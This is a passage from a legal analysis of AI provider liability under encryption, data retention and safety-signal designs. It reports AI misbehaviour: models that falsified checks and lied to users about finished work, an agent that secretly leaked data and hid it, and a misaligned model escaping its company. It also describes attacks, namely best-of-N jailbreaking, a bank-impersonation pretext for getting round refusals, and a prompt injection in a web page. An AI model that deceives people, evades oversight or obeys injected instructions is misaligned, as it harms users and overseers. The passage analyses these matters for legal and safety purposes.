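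These weaknesses matter less for liability than for privacy. A flaw that somebody at Meta might have exploited does not give the company knowledge of any conversation. But a provider that tells a court it cannot look will probably have to prove it. Its opponents will also point out that it writes the software and could release a version that reports more.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses much the same design for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes every production version of its software and gives researchers a test environment, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, while Meta keeps its models and their standing instructions private. Confer, a chatbot from Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike, also runs its model inside a TEE.

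The Swiss company Proton launched its chatbot Lumo in 2025. Proton encrypts saved conversations so that it cannot read them, but at launch its servers processed readable text outside a TEE while the model was answering, and users relied on Proton's promise not to log that text. A court would have reason to treat Lumo's handling of text at that stage more like a zero-data-retention service than like Incognito Chat.

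### Moderation inside the TEE

Meta's staff cannot check the conversations, so any check has to run inside the TEE. According to *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (Chan, 2026), Cathcart told reporters that the chatbot will steer users toward helpful information if it can, then refuse to answer, and eventually stop interacting with them.

The simplest safeguard is to train the model itself to refuse requests such as how to build a bomb. A provider can also run classifiers, separate models that check questions and answers for harmful content and can trigger a refusal on their own. Christakis and Swire name several of Meta's classifiers, but their source is a Meta page about an older model, Llama 3, so Incognito Chat may use different ones. In the message-summary service that Bakos Lang and colleagues examined, a second model checked each summary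 against Meta's standards.

Meta designed the system so that the company cannot see what a classifier decides. The system also hides the size of the traffic between the classifiers and the rest of the service, because traffic patterns might reveal the result.

Christakis and Swire add that a user who keeps trying to get around the safeguards can be temporarily blocked. Anonymity probably limits how well this works. The TEE keeps no data and cannot identify users, so it cannot by itself detect that a blocked user has started a new chat. A block that lasts beyond one chat would have to be stored on the phone, where a determined criminal might remove it, or Meta would have to let some information leave the TEE.

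Finally, users can report a conversation, which sends it to Meta for a person to review. This works fairly well in a messaging app, because someone who receives a threat can report it. But a fraudster using a chatbot is the only person in the conversation, so nobody else can report it.

Incognito Chat has no equivalent of the review that led OpenAI to ban the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Its safeguards cannot alert an employee, so nobody at Meta can call the police or a parent, or notice that several suspicious chats are related. This is partly Meta's choice, because a provider could write TEE software that sends a short warning, as some of the systems in the next section do.

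Christakis and Swire expect fewer referrals to the police as a result, but they argue that the police still have plenty of other evidence, such as location records and data from people's devices. That is a good answer when a crime has already happened. If the ring steals money, for instance, the bank transfers remain. But the chat may be the only warning of an attack, so the argument is weaker when the aim is prevention.

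The safeguards will also miss some of the harmful requests that get past them in any chatbot, including requests framed as fiction and those built up to over many messages. These failures are harder to discover and fix when the provider cannot read the chats. It has to rely on its own tests, user reports, and anything it can learn from other chats it can still read.

### "No knowledge, no liability"

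Christakis and Swire sum up the legal effect of this design as "no knowledge, no liability". They say the suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies all depend on what the provider knew or should have known. A company that monitors carefully therefore builds a record that plaintiffs and prosecutors can use against it. By giving up its ability to read the chats, Meta has also given up "the capacity to be later found to have known".

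They immediately qualify the slogan. Plaintiffs could apparently still argue that the provider *should* have known enough to reduce the harm. Courts and regulators would then have to judge the service's design, including what the provider trained its model to refuse and set the classifiers to catch.

"No knowledge, no liability" is roughly right for claims that depend on the company knowing about a particular user, as long as nobody outside the company sends it good evidence. But the recent suits don't all depend on knowledge, as the design claims in *Garcia* show.

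Christakis and Swire also point out that Meta's own model writes half of the conversation in Incognito Chat, so the company originates text that it cannot inspect. On an encrypted messenger, the users write all the messages and the company only carries them. They raise this difference as a new feature of the debate over police access to encrypted services, but it also works against the provider by making Section 230 a doubtful defense and giving the victims a product to criticize.

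Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, had a similar worry. According to eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*, he told the BBC that there might be too little accountability for the AI's responses.

Such claims may be hard to prove without the chats. Unlike the chats on Adam Raine's phone, an Incognito Chat would be gone unless the user had taken a screenshot or switched on WhatsApp's optional record of private requests. The provider would also have no refusal counts like those OpenAI cites in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

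A court could get around part of this problem by testing the model. Experts for the victims could put similar questions to the version that was running at the time. Cloudflare's log should help identify that version, since Meta records a fingerprint of each model there. Tests would not prove what the chatbot told a particular person, but they could show whether it was reasonably safe, and nobody would have to give up a private chat.

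### The fraud ring and the unreadable chatbot

Suppose the fraud ring described earlier uses a chatbot built like Incognito Chat. Millions of people use the service, nearly all of them lawfully, and the provider advertises it for private questions about health and money. The model refuses explicit requests for scam letters, and a classifier inside the TEE checks the model's answers.

The ring gets around both safeguards by claiming to work for the bank. It asks the model to write an urgent notice to customers whose accounts are at risk and to translate it. The ring then mails the notice to several thousand pensioners, and the provider receives no complaints until the money is gone.

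*Aimster* is a copyright case, but its four conditions are a useful guide to whether a court would call the provider willfully blind, and none of them is present here. The provider has no reason to suspect most of its users and has not invited anyone to commit fraud. It can easily show that the chatbot has lawful uses and that encrypting questions about a disease or a debt is valuable.

Cathcart has said that many people feel uncomfortable sharing personal information with the company, but surveys of users would be better evidence of that.

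*Cox* concerns copyright, so it does not govern the pensioners' claims. It would matter if the bank sued the provider because the ring copied the bank's standard letter. The bank would lose a contributory copyright claim, with or without encryption, because the provider neither encouraged copying nor sold a service tailored to it. The bank might do better under trademark law if it could tell the provider which user to cut off.

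The pensioners would probably start with aiding and abetting. Under *Taamneh* the provider should win, because it had only general knowledge of fraud and treated the ring like any other user. Being unable to read the letter helps the provider because it keeps that knowledge general. *Taamneh* interpreted a federal terrorism statute, so state courts can apply a different rule to fraud, though most also require knowledge.

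Even a complaint from the bank might not change this result. The bank has a paper letter that does not show which account produced it, and the provider cannot search its users' chats to find out. Like the lists that Luvdarts sent to the phone companies, the complaint would show misuse but not who was responsible. The answer would be different if the ring had sent its letter over WhatsApp, because the victims would have a phone number. The provider could close the account linked to that number, or perhaps stop issuing it the anonymous passes that the private service requires.

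In a negligence claim, the pensioners could argue that a careful company would have tested whether its model accepts any user's claim to work for a bank, and would have limited how many letters one user could produce. The provider could not blame encryption for its failure to do either. Meta's passes already let it limit the number of requests without identifying anyone.

But the pensioners lost only money, and US courts are reluctant to let strangers sue over carelessness that causes purely financial loss. In 2019 California's highest court ruled that businesses could not recover income they lost when a huge gas leak drove away nearby residents, because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. It is also unclear whether the provider owes strangers any duty, so the provider would probably win.

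Product liability has the same limit, since it generally covers injuries and damaged property but not stolen savings. The pensioners would also have to persuade the court that the chatbot is a product, so the provider would probably win again. If the chatbot had helped a user plan a violent attack, the financial-loss rule would not protect the provider.

So the provider probably wins on every claim, but its inability to read the chats clearly helps only with aiding and abetting.

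### Changing one fact at a time

The results depend heavily on the facts. Each column of the table changes only one fact, showing what would probably happen if the provider had marketed the service to criminals, had internal evidence of heavy abuse, or had put no safeguards inside the TEE.

| Question | Marketing to criminals | Evidence of heavy abuse | No safeguards in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
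| Willful blindness, using *Aimster* as a guide | Likely if criminals make up most of the users | Possible, depending on the share of abuse and when the provider learned of it | Unlikely on this fact alone |
| Contributory copyright infringement under *Cox* | Liable if the marketing encouraged infringement | Not liable | Not liable |
| Aiding and abetting fraud | Probably liable | Probably not liable without evidence about the ring | Probably not liable |
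| Negligence | Stronger claim, but the pensioners would hardly need it | Stronger claim, though financial loss is still an obstacle | Much stronger claim, with the same obstacle |
| Product liability | Little change | Helps to show that the provider knew the risk | Much stronger claim if someone is physically hurt |

Marketing makes the biggest difference. If the provider posted on a forum for scammers that nobody would ever see their scripts, it would be offering privacy to criminals and could no longer present it as an innocent feature. The case would resemble Phantom Secure, and prosecutors might charge the provider with conspiracy. The rule about financial loss would not protect it, because that rule covers carelessness, not deliberately helping a fraud.

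Meta could have internal evidence of abuse in chats it cannot read, because it also runs an ordinary chatbot whose conversations it can read. It could measure fraud there and use the result to estimate fraud in Incognito Chat. The estimate might well be too low, since criminals banned from the ordinary chatbot would have a good reason to move to Incognito Chat. Complaints and the web searches that leave the TEE would also provide clues.

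If an internal study estimated that scammers run 30% of the private service's accounts, any given account would still probably be innocent. At 80%, the provider would have reason to think that most accounts were fraudulent, and the argument from *Aimster* would be much stronger. Even then, a court might follow *Viacom* and require more specific knowledge.

If the company encrypted the chats after finding the fraud, the victims could argue that it did so to avoid learning more. That argument would be very hard to answer if the company had predicted in a memo that encryption would end awkward questions from the police.

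A provider with no safeguards inside the TEE has a different problem. Its model might, for example, write a letter to trick pensioners for anyone who openly asks. Privacy doesn't excuse this, because the model could refuse inside the TEE without revealing anything to the company. Such a safeguard is the kind of inexpensive precaution that Arrow and the other economists wanted the law to encourage. Copyright law after *Cox* and the law of aiding and abetting mostly tolerate its omission, but negligence and product liability do not. Because the provider cannot monitor its users to catch what the model lets through, a court could also reasonably expect it to test the model more thoroughly before launch.

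### Can a private chatbot comply with the companion-chatbot laws?

New York and California require companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a message that refers them to a crisis service. Companion chatbots are those designed for or capable of an ongoing, humanlike relationship with the user. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's Senate Bill 243 in January 2026.

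Incognito Chat may fall outside both laws, because it forgets everything when a session ends. California's law, as enacted, covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, and New York's covers only those that retain information from earlier sessions. But Cathcart told WIRED that WhatsApp may let users keep some or all of their private conversations. That would make it easier to argue that the laws apply, particularly California's.

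A provider can carry out the main duty entirely inside a TEE. A classifier detects that the user may be suicidal, and the chatbot replies with a crisis line number. Christakis and Swire note that providers generally train their models to direct such users to expert help anyway. As enacted, neither law requires the company to alert an employee, a parent or the police. A private chatbot can therefore comply with both laws and still be unable to do what the Tumbler Ridge families say OpenAI should have done.

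New York also requires a notice at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. California requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. The phone app could handle both by running the timer and, if the account belongs to a minor, sending the TEE that fact without the user's name.

The hardest requirement is that, from July 2027, companies covered by the California law must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. Meta's present design hides every classifier's decisions from the company, so Meta would have to let a count of referrals leave the TEE. The system already exports simple numerical counters for maintenance, so Meta could probably add one for crisis referrals. A yearly total from millions of chats would not identify anyone, and the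 law does not require users' personal information.

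## Retention and safety signals: OpenAI and Anthropic's business customers

Meta's staff learn nothing about an Incognito Chat unless the user reports it, even when the safeguards inside the TEE detect something alarming. OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 working on a compromise for business customers who want similar privacy. The provider's software scans the content and, if it finds a suspicious pattern, produces a safety signal, a short label such as "fraud, high severity". The provider's employees do not read the content, but they may learn enough from a label to make ignoring it legally risky.

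### What zero data retention covers

Business customers usually connect their own software to a model through an API, which lets the software send requests automatically. By default, OpenAI keeps these requests and the model's answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Customers approved for zero data retention (ZDR) can keep their content out of those logs. In return, they agree to take responsibility for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules and for any moderation or reporting the law requires. Fraud victims never signed that agreement, so it does not stop them from suing OpenAI.

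Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps possible matches for a person to review, even for ZDR customers, because it must report apparent abuse material. Anthropic keeps files that a ZDR customer uploads through one of its services until the customer deletes them. A provider should check for exceptions like these before it tells a court that it has no customer content.

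Still, a provider cannot hand over content it never kept. In The New York Times' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

### Misuse spread over many requests

Automated checks can examine a ZDR customer's request before the provider deletes it, but a single request often looks harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask either question, but together they could be preparation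 for a break-in.

Attackers can also send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one works, a method called best-of-N jailbreaking. If each version independently has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. A provider that deletes each request immediately cannot connect the successful one with the hundreds of failures before it.

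The fraud ring's work has a similar pattern. Urgent customer notices in the names of 30 different banks, all from one account, don't look like ordinary business writing, even though a single notice would.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its new Mythos-class models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that its employees cannot read the stored conversations by default. If the software flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic normally deletes the data after 30 days but may keep flagged content longer. The change did not affect consumers because Anthropic already kept their chats.

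Many business customers objected. Banks, hospitals and law firms hold information that they have promised or are legally required to protect. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its secret questions.

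In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks" but acknowledged that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt one too.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not adopt one. On August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents as a way to find patterns across requests while keeping ZDR. It works in four steps:

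1. The customer's requests and the model's answers go into storage that the customer controls. Alternatively, they go into encrypted storage at OpenAI, with the customer controlling the keys.
2. OpenAI's software reads related requests together.
3. If the software finds likely misuse, OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can choose to share the content in order to appeal or explain.

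OpenAI says in its newsletter that its systems discard the data after analyzing it and keep only the signals. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

OpenAI published a technical white paper on September 22. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that PSP limits what each review can disclose, but that limiting the total disclosed over repeated reviews remains an open problem. A signal with 16 possible values carries at most four bits, so a thousand reviews could disclose up to 4,000 bits, enough for about 500 characters of text. Someone would have to write the software to smuggle text out this way, and signals used as intended would reveal much less. But a court would need to know how many signals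 a provider had received, as well as how short they were.

By November, OpenAI offered two versions of PSP. One requires customers to set up their own storage. In the other, OpenAI stores encrypted logs that its employees may review only if the law requires it. OpenAI has also reserved the power, called Safety Retention, to keep and read content that its classifiers flag. It can do this only if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse, and it must first notify the customer in writing.

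### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

At the start of September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers helped develop it. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen passwords.

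The alerts go to the customer, whose own employees investigate them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm's security team must now staff the alert queue.

Willing describes this as a reversal, but 30-day retention was still the default in late November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it to every Fable and Mythos model, including the 5.2 versions added on November 9, and still describes EFS as rolling out in phases from the fall. Until EFS reaches them, eligible customers may use the Fable models with ZDR for their internal business applications.

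| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who holds the keys | What reaches the provider's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud company that hosts the model | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer uses its own keys | Flagged content, through a logged process |
| PSP with customer storage | On infrastructure the customer controls | The customer | The category and severity of each alert |
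| PSP with OpenAI storage | On OpenAI's servers | The customer, according to OpenAI's August announcement | The category and severity, plus content if the law requires human review |
| EFS with all its privacy options | In the customer's cloud account | The customer | No content, since alerts go to the customer |

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that content can be hidden from a company's employees without being hidden from its software. To find misuse, software that the provider wrote has to read the requests, wherever they are. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit when they announced their plans.

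If somebody used the temporary ZDR option for an attack spread over many requests, the victims would quote Anthropic's statement that retention was essential for detecting such attacks. Anthropic could answer that it limited the option to eligible businesses' internal use, kept its real-time classifiers running and could withdraw the option from anyone who misused it. These precautions would probably be a good answer to a negligence claim, but the risk report makes it hard for Anthropic to call such an attack unforeseeable.

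### Is a safety signal knowledge?

A company usually knows what its employees learn at work, but it is less clear that it knows what its software has detected if no employee sees the result. Under PSP, though, OpenAI receives signals in order to decide whether to act on them, so it could not easily say that it knew nothing.

A fraud signal about a particular account is much more specific than the general knowledge in *Taamneh* or the lists of titles in *Luvdarts*, but it does not identify a victim or a letter. If the customer runs an app for a million people, the signal might identify only the customer, not the person using the app. Similarly, the notices sent to Cox identified a household's connection but not who had used it.

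How much a signal proves depends on how accurate it is. The provider in the earlier example expects one account in 200 to belong to a fraudster, so 500 of every 100,000 accounts are fraudulent. If its software flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones, it will flag 450 accounts correctly and 995 wrongly. Only about 31% of the flagged accounts will be fraudulent, well short of the high probability that *Global-Tech* requires. If the software instead flags only one honest account in 10,000, it will flag about ten accounts wrongly, and about 98% of the flagged accounts will be fraudulent.

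The provider's own accuracy tests would therefore be important evidence. Under *Global-Tech*, a court considers what the defendant actually believed, and a company that had measured 98% accuracy could hardly claim that it doubted a signal. Repeated signals about one account may add less evidence than they seem to, because a novelist writing about a con artist could set off the same false alarm every day.

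Ignoring a signal is not automatically willful blindness. A provider with a backlog of unread alerts may only be reckless, but one that orders its staff never to ask customers about fraud alerts has taken a deliberate step to avoid learning the truth. A provider's original decision to receive labels without content is easier to defend, because it came before the provider suspected anyone.

Safety Retention makes OpenAI's position harder to defend. If OpenAI kept receiving accurate signals about one account and its managers refused to use Safety Retention because they feared what they might read, the victims would have a strong argument for willful blindness. OpenAI could reply that it must notify the customer first, which would warn a criminal, but it could still close the account.

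Even a reliable signal would prove only what the provider knew. Victims suing for aiding and abetting would still need evidence of culpable participation, and signals would add little to a contributory copyright claim after *Cox*.

Anthropic's staff may know less under EFS because the alerts go to the customer. If a thief has stolen a bank's password, an alert lets the bank change it. But if the customer is a fraud ring posing as a marketing firm, the alert reaches only the people committing the fraud. A court might reasonably ask whether the provider had another way to catch dishonest customers, such as checking who they were before giving them access.

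These systems also move some legal risk to honest customers. A label such as "violence, high severity" would give the police little to act on, while the customer has the text and may be able to identify the person who wrote it. If an employee used a company's chatbot to plan a shooting, the victims could accuse the employer of ignoring the full alert, much as the Tumbler Ridge families accuse OpenAI.

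A provider that acts on every signal may treat honest customers unfairly. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals among the remaining challenges for such systems. A security firm that tests its clients' defenses could look like an attacker, and to win an appeal it might have to show OpenAI the confidential work that PSP was supposed to protect.

### Can victims get the logs?

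*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether someone suing it could obtain logs on a customer's servers. Federal court rules require a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". A provider can argue that it does not control data its customer stores and encrypts. A plaintiff would answer that the provider's software reads the data every day.

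The plaintiffs may not need to win that argument, because they can subpoena the customer. That gives them an advantage over victims of an Incognito Chat user, whose conversations may no longer exist anywhere. But they would have to act quickly if the customer kept the logs for only 30 days.

### The cost of monitoring in private

In *Aimster*, Posner asked whether reducing infringement would have been disproportionately costly, and Aimster offered no evidence. The dispute over Anthropic's rule provides evidence for both sides.

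Some businesses restricted or gave up their use of Anthropic's most capable models because they did not want Anthropic to hold their data for 30 days. A private AI service accused of hiding misuse could help its defense by calling such customers to testify that they value privacy from the provider itself. Aimster never called such witnesses.

But PSP and EFS count against a provider that offers privacy with no monitoring, because they suggest that it could offer both. The added cost to customers also looks modest. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, though customers who use their own storage pay their cloud company to store and move the data. A customer that sends ten million requests a month, at 20 kilobytes each, would fill 200 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte, storing that for a month would cost $4. Running the software that reads those requests would presumably cost far more, and a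 provider that charges no fee has to pay for it.

A court would need to know how much misuse these systems prevent as well as what they cost, but the companies announced them without publishing detection rates. A cheap system that misses most attacks would be poor evidence that another provider could have substantially reduced misuse.

The other provider could also reply that a precaution does not become everyone's duty just because one company offers it. OpenAI and Anthropic have large engineering teams, and their business customers have cloud accounts and security staff who can answer alerts. A five-person company that runs a private chatbot for the public has neither advantage. Its users have no security staff to investigate an alert, and a criminal could ignore one.

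Courts do not always let an industry set its own standard, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but radios were cheap and reliable, and nearly any tug could carry one.

PSP and EFS are not yet well proven. The comparison would be strongest against another large AI company that sold similar models to banks without monitoring across requests, and much weaker against a small consumer service. It would matter mainly in negligence and product liability cases.

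### CORDE: recording each disclosure first

A short safety signal protects privacy only if nothing else leaves with it. Shiina and colleagues built CORDE, a system that lets users check this. It releases a user's data from a trusted execution environment (TEE) only after recording what will leave, who will receive it and why.

Before the software sends the provider a fraud signal, it submits the exact signal, the recipient and the reason to a separate log, which also runs inside a TEE. The software must not send anything until the log confirms that it has saved the record.

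The log numbers each user's records in order and signs them. When the user asks for the records, the log also signs the latest number, so the user can detect a missing entry. The user's device can also check that the AI service is writing to the same log the user is reading. Without this check, the provider could keep one log with all the disclosures and show the user another without them.

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with an AI agent that was keeping a confidential reference number for a user. The user asked for a café's opening hours, and the café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address without telling the user. The agent obeyed and then reported only the opening hours. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the user could see in the log exactly what the agent had sent. A second agent then investigated inside the TEE and reported the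 cause to the provider without revealing the number.

To measure the delay, they ran 723 tasks in which an agent used simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 153.66 seconds without the log and 154.34 seconds with it, an increase of 0.44%. Recording took about 0.8 seconds per task, roughly 0.5% of the total. The agent completed the same 96 tasks with and without the log.

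That is good evidence that recording disclosures doesn't have to slow a service much. But the comparison system also ran in a TEE, so the figure excludes any slowdown from the TEE itself. The percentage would be higher with a faster model. If a task with the same number of disclosures took 15 seconds, the 0.8 seconds would add about 5%.

The log could help a provider in court. If accused of reading a customer's plans, the provider could point to a complete record containing only a label. Its opponents could still question the hardware or the software, since CORDE relies on the TEE being secure and on someone having reviewed the code. They could also ask whether the provider had hidden extra information in an innocent-looking signal. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider would avoid this because the record could be examined later.

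The same log could hurt the provider by showing what it did receive. If the provider got 14 accurate fraud signals about one account before the ring robbed the pensioners, it could not plausibly deny receiving them. The log would not change what the provider knew, but would make that knowledge easier to prove. On balance, the log should help a provider that acts on its signals, because the provider can show how little it saw and that it responded reasonably to what it saw.

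If a provider uses CORDE for safety signals, the user can inspect each record as soon as it is saved. A fraud ring could learn that the provider had received a signal and move to another service before anyone acted. The provider could delay access to records about suspected crimes, but honest users could not confirm during the delay that they were seeing every record.

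## Opaque models and downloadable models: two other kinds of not knowing

Encryption, deletion and safety signals all affect what a provider knows about its users. A developer may also not know what its own model will do. OpenAI could read Van Rootselaar's messages, but reading them did not let it predict how ChatGPT would answer the next one. This is model opacity, the limited ability of anyone, including the developer, to explain or predict a model's outputs.

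A developer that lets people download its model knows even less, because it cannot see the users and does not fully understand the model.

### Why opacity is not willful blindness

Programmers choose each rule in an ordinary program. A modern AI model consists instead of a vast array of numbers called weights, as the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The developer can look up any weight but will not find one that means "refuse to write letters for fraudsters".

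An AI developer that cannot interpret its own model has not taken the deliberate step to avoid knowledge that *Global-Tech* requires. Aimster could have offered the same service without encrypting the traffic so that it could not read it, but an AI developer has no equally capable, transparent model to use instead. The developer chose a technique that it knew to be opaque, but that choice did not cut off information it would otherwise have had. This argument should hold even under *Heredia*, where the motive for avoiding knowledge is irrelevant, because prosecutors must still prove that the defendant avoided it.

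Opacity is a much weaker defense to negligence. Some scholars fear that victims cannot prove carelessness if nobody can explain what happened inside the model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts judge careless people without understanding the neuroscience behind their actions. Courts can look at how the company tested the model, why the company released it and how often the model caused harm. He found no case in which a developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks that argument would invite punitive damages, since the company would be admitting that it released something dangerous that it could not make safer. Developers, including OpenAI in *Raine*, instead say that they took reasonable precautions.

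Gabriel Weil, another law professor, thinks negligence law fails when current science offers no precaution that the developer should have taken. He would hold developers liable without proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless, as selling a drug can be. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's answer is a good one where the remaining risk was large and the developer knew about it. Weil is still partly right where the risk looked small, because a jury would then have to find that a reasonable company would have kept a useful model off the market.

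### Skipping a test and stopping one

A developer can still supply the deliberate step by refusing to find out something that it could easily learn.

Suppose a company is about to release a new version of the chatbot the fraud ring used. Testers who claimed to work for a bank got the old version to write the ring's letter in 38 of 50 trials, and the engineers have done nothing to make the new version more cautious. The safety team asks to repeat the trials, which would take two days and cost $20,000. A manager refuses because a bad result would end up in a document. The manager believes the new version very probably has the same weakness and has deliberately avoided confirming it, which would satisfy both parts of the *Global-Tech* test. If the manager had refused only because the launch date was close, that would look more like recklessness. If nobody had thought of repeating the trials,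 the company would at most be negligent.

Another company plans 200 test conversations with a simulated suicidal teenager and will release its chatbot only if it responds dangerously in no more than four. The chatbot does so in three of the first 40, so it can do so only once more in the remaining 160. Even if its true failure rate were 2%, the highest rate the test allows, the chance of at most one more failure would be 0.98^160 + 160 × 0.02 × 0.98^159, or about 17%. The results so far suggest a rate well above 2%. An executive stops the test and tells the board that no completed test has found a problem. The executive has good reason to think the chatbot would fail the test and has prevented the result that would prove it. The company would have an innocent explanation if the testing software had broken and the company had then fixed it and restarted the test.

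In both examples, the company is blind to a fact about its model rather than a fact about any user, so the manager's refusal would not make the company the ring's accomplice under *Taamneh*. The refusal would matter more if the company had told the public that the chatbot was safe, as in Nevada's suit against Meta, or if the victims sought punitive damages.

In a negligence claim, a jury can ask whether the test was worth running. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a common but contested formula for deciding this, under which conduct is negligent if the probability of harm multiplied by the loss exceeds the burden of avoiding it. If the $20,000 trials had a 1% chance of preventing $10 million in injuries, their expected benefit would have been $100,000.

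Victims must also show that the test would have made a difference, for example by leading the company to delay the release. That is hard to prove when nobody ran the test. According to Ramakrishnan, courts often help plaintiffs with this. Some let a jury infer that an omission caused the accident if the omission was careless because it made that kind of accident more likely.

### The incentive not to test

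Companies have a reason to behave like the manager. Masnick made this point about Meta's internal warnings, and Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley made it earlier about AI models' output in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of cyber insurance, where companies and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and hide investigation findings so that nobody can use them to prove negligence.

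Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive to stay ignorant may be worse in AI than in other dangerous industries, because regulators can order tests of chemicals and recalls of cars. Holding developers liable even when they were not careless would not remove this incentive, since a test could still produce the evidence that the model caused the harm. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that injures someone and fails to take reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident. That would make ignorance more expensive, but he doubts that any change to liability rules will be enough without regulation.

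### What developers could find out in 2026

By 2026 a developer could learn a good deal about its model before releasing it. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI disclosed in June that one of its models had reached the company's threshold for meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. When the evaluation group METR asked AI companies what misbehavior they had seen in their own models, their answers included falsified checks and lies to users about whether a task was finished.

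Interpretability researchers look inside a model for the causes of its behavior. They usually need the weights, so on a private model this work is generally open to the developer but not to customers. The methods do not yet make models predictable, so a court should not assume they would have exposed every danger. But the court could fairly ask why a company ignored a warning from its own interpretability team.

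Developers learn from incident reports about dangers that appeared in other companies' models. Ramakrishnan mentions the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from the AI company that was using it internally and causing trouble outside. Once developers have read about such an event, they will find it hard to call the next one unforeseeable.

Tests before release still cannot find everything. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can become more capable after training. Users can let it compute for longer, connect it to better tools, or combine it with restricted data. One new technique for using extra computation let a small downloadable model, Qwen3-4B, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A developer that tested the small model without this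 technique would have underestimated it, but that could not be willful blindness if the technique did not yet exist.

Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources and time could get a model to do, rather than looking for the model's absolute limit. That would also be a sensible legal standard. A careful company should test what a fraud ring with a few thousand dollars could achieve, but it need not anticipate everything a foreign intelligence service might do with secret data.

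### Laws that limit the freedom not to test

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. The law does not prescribe particular tests, so a developer can promise less than it could do. But if an executive cancels a test that the company promised in its framework, the company may face a penalty whatever the reason.

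SB 53 would not have helped the pensioners. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. As *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out, the law requires companies to report critical safety incidents and penalizes those that do not, but it creates no new liability for the harm itself. Victims of a catastrophe could still use a developer's published framework as evidence of what the company thought a careful developer should do.

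New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in January 2027, imposes similar duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents. Ramakrishnan quotes both states' definitions of the gravest harms, which include some conduct by a model acting on its own that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer covered by these laws therefore cannot treat its model's independent behavior as outside its responsibility.

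The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, but those that refuse to sign it must still obey the Act. The duty to evaluate these models applies even if the developer publishes the weights. Goemans and colleagues note that the code also requires monitoring after release, which is difficult when the model runs on other people's computers. A developer would have to rely on outside research, public reports of misuse and whatever users chose to tell it.

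### California's ban on blaming the machine

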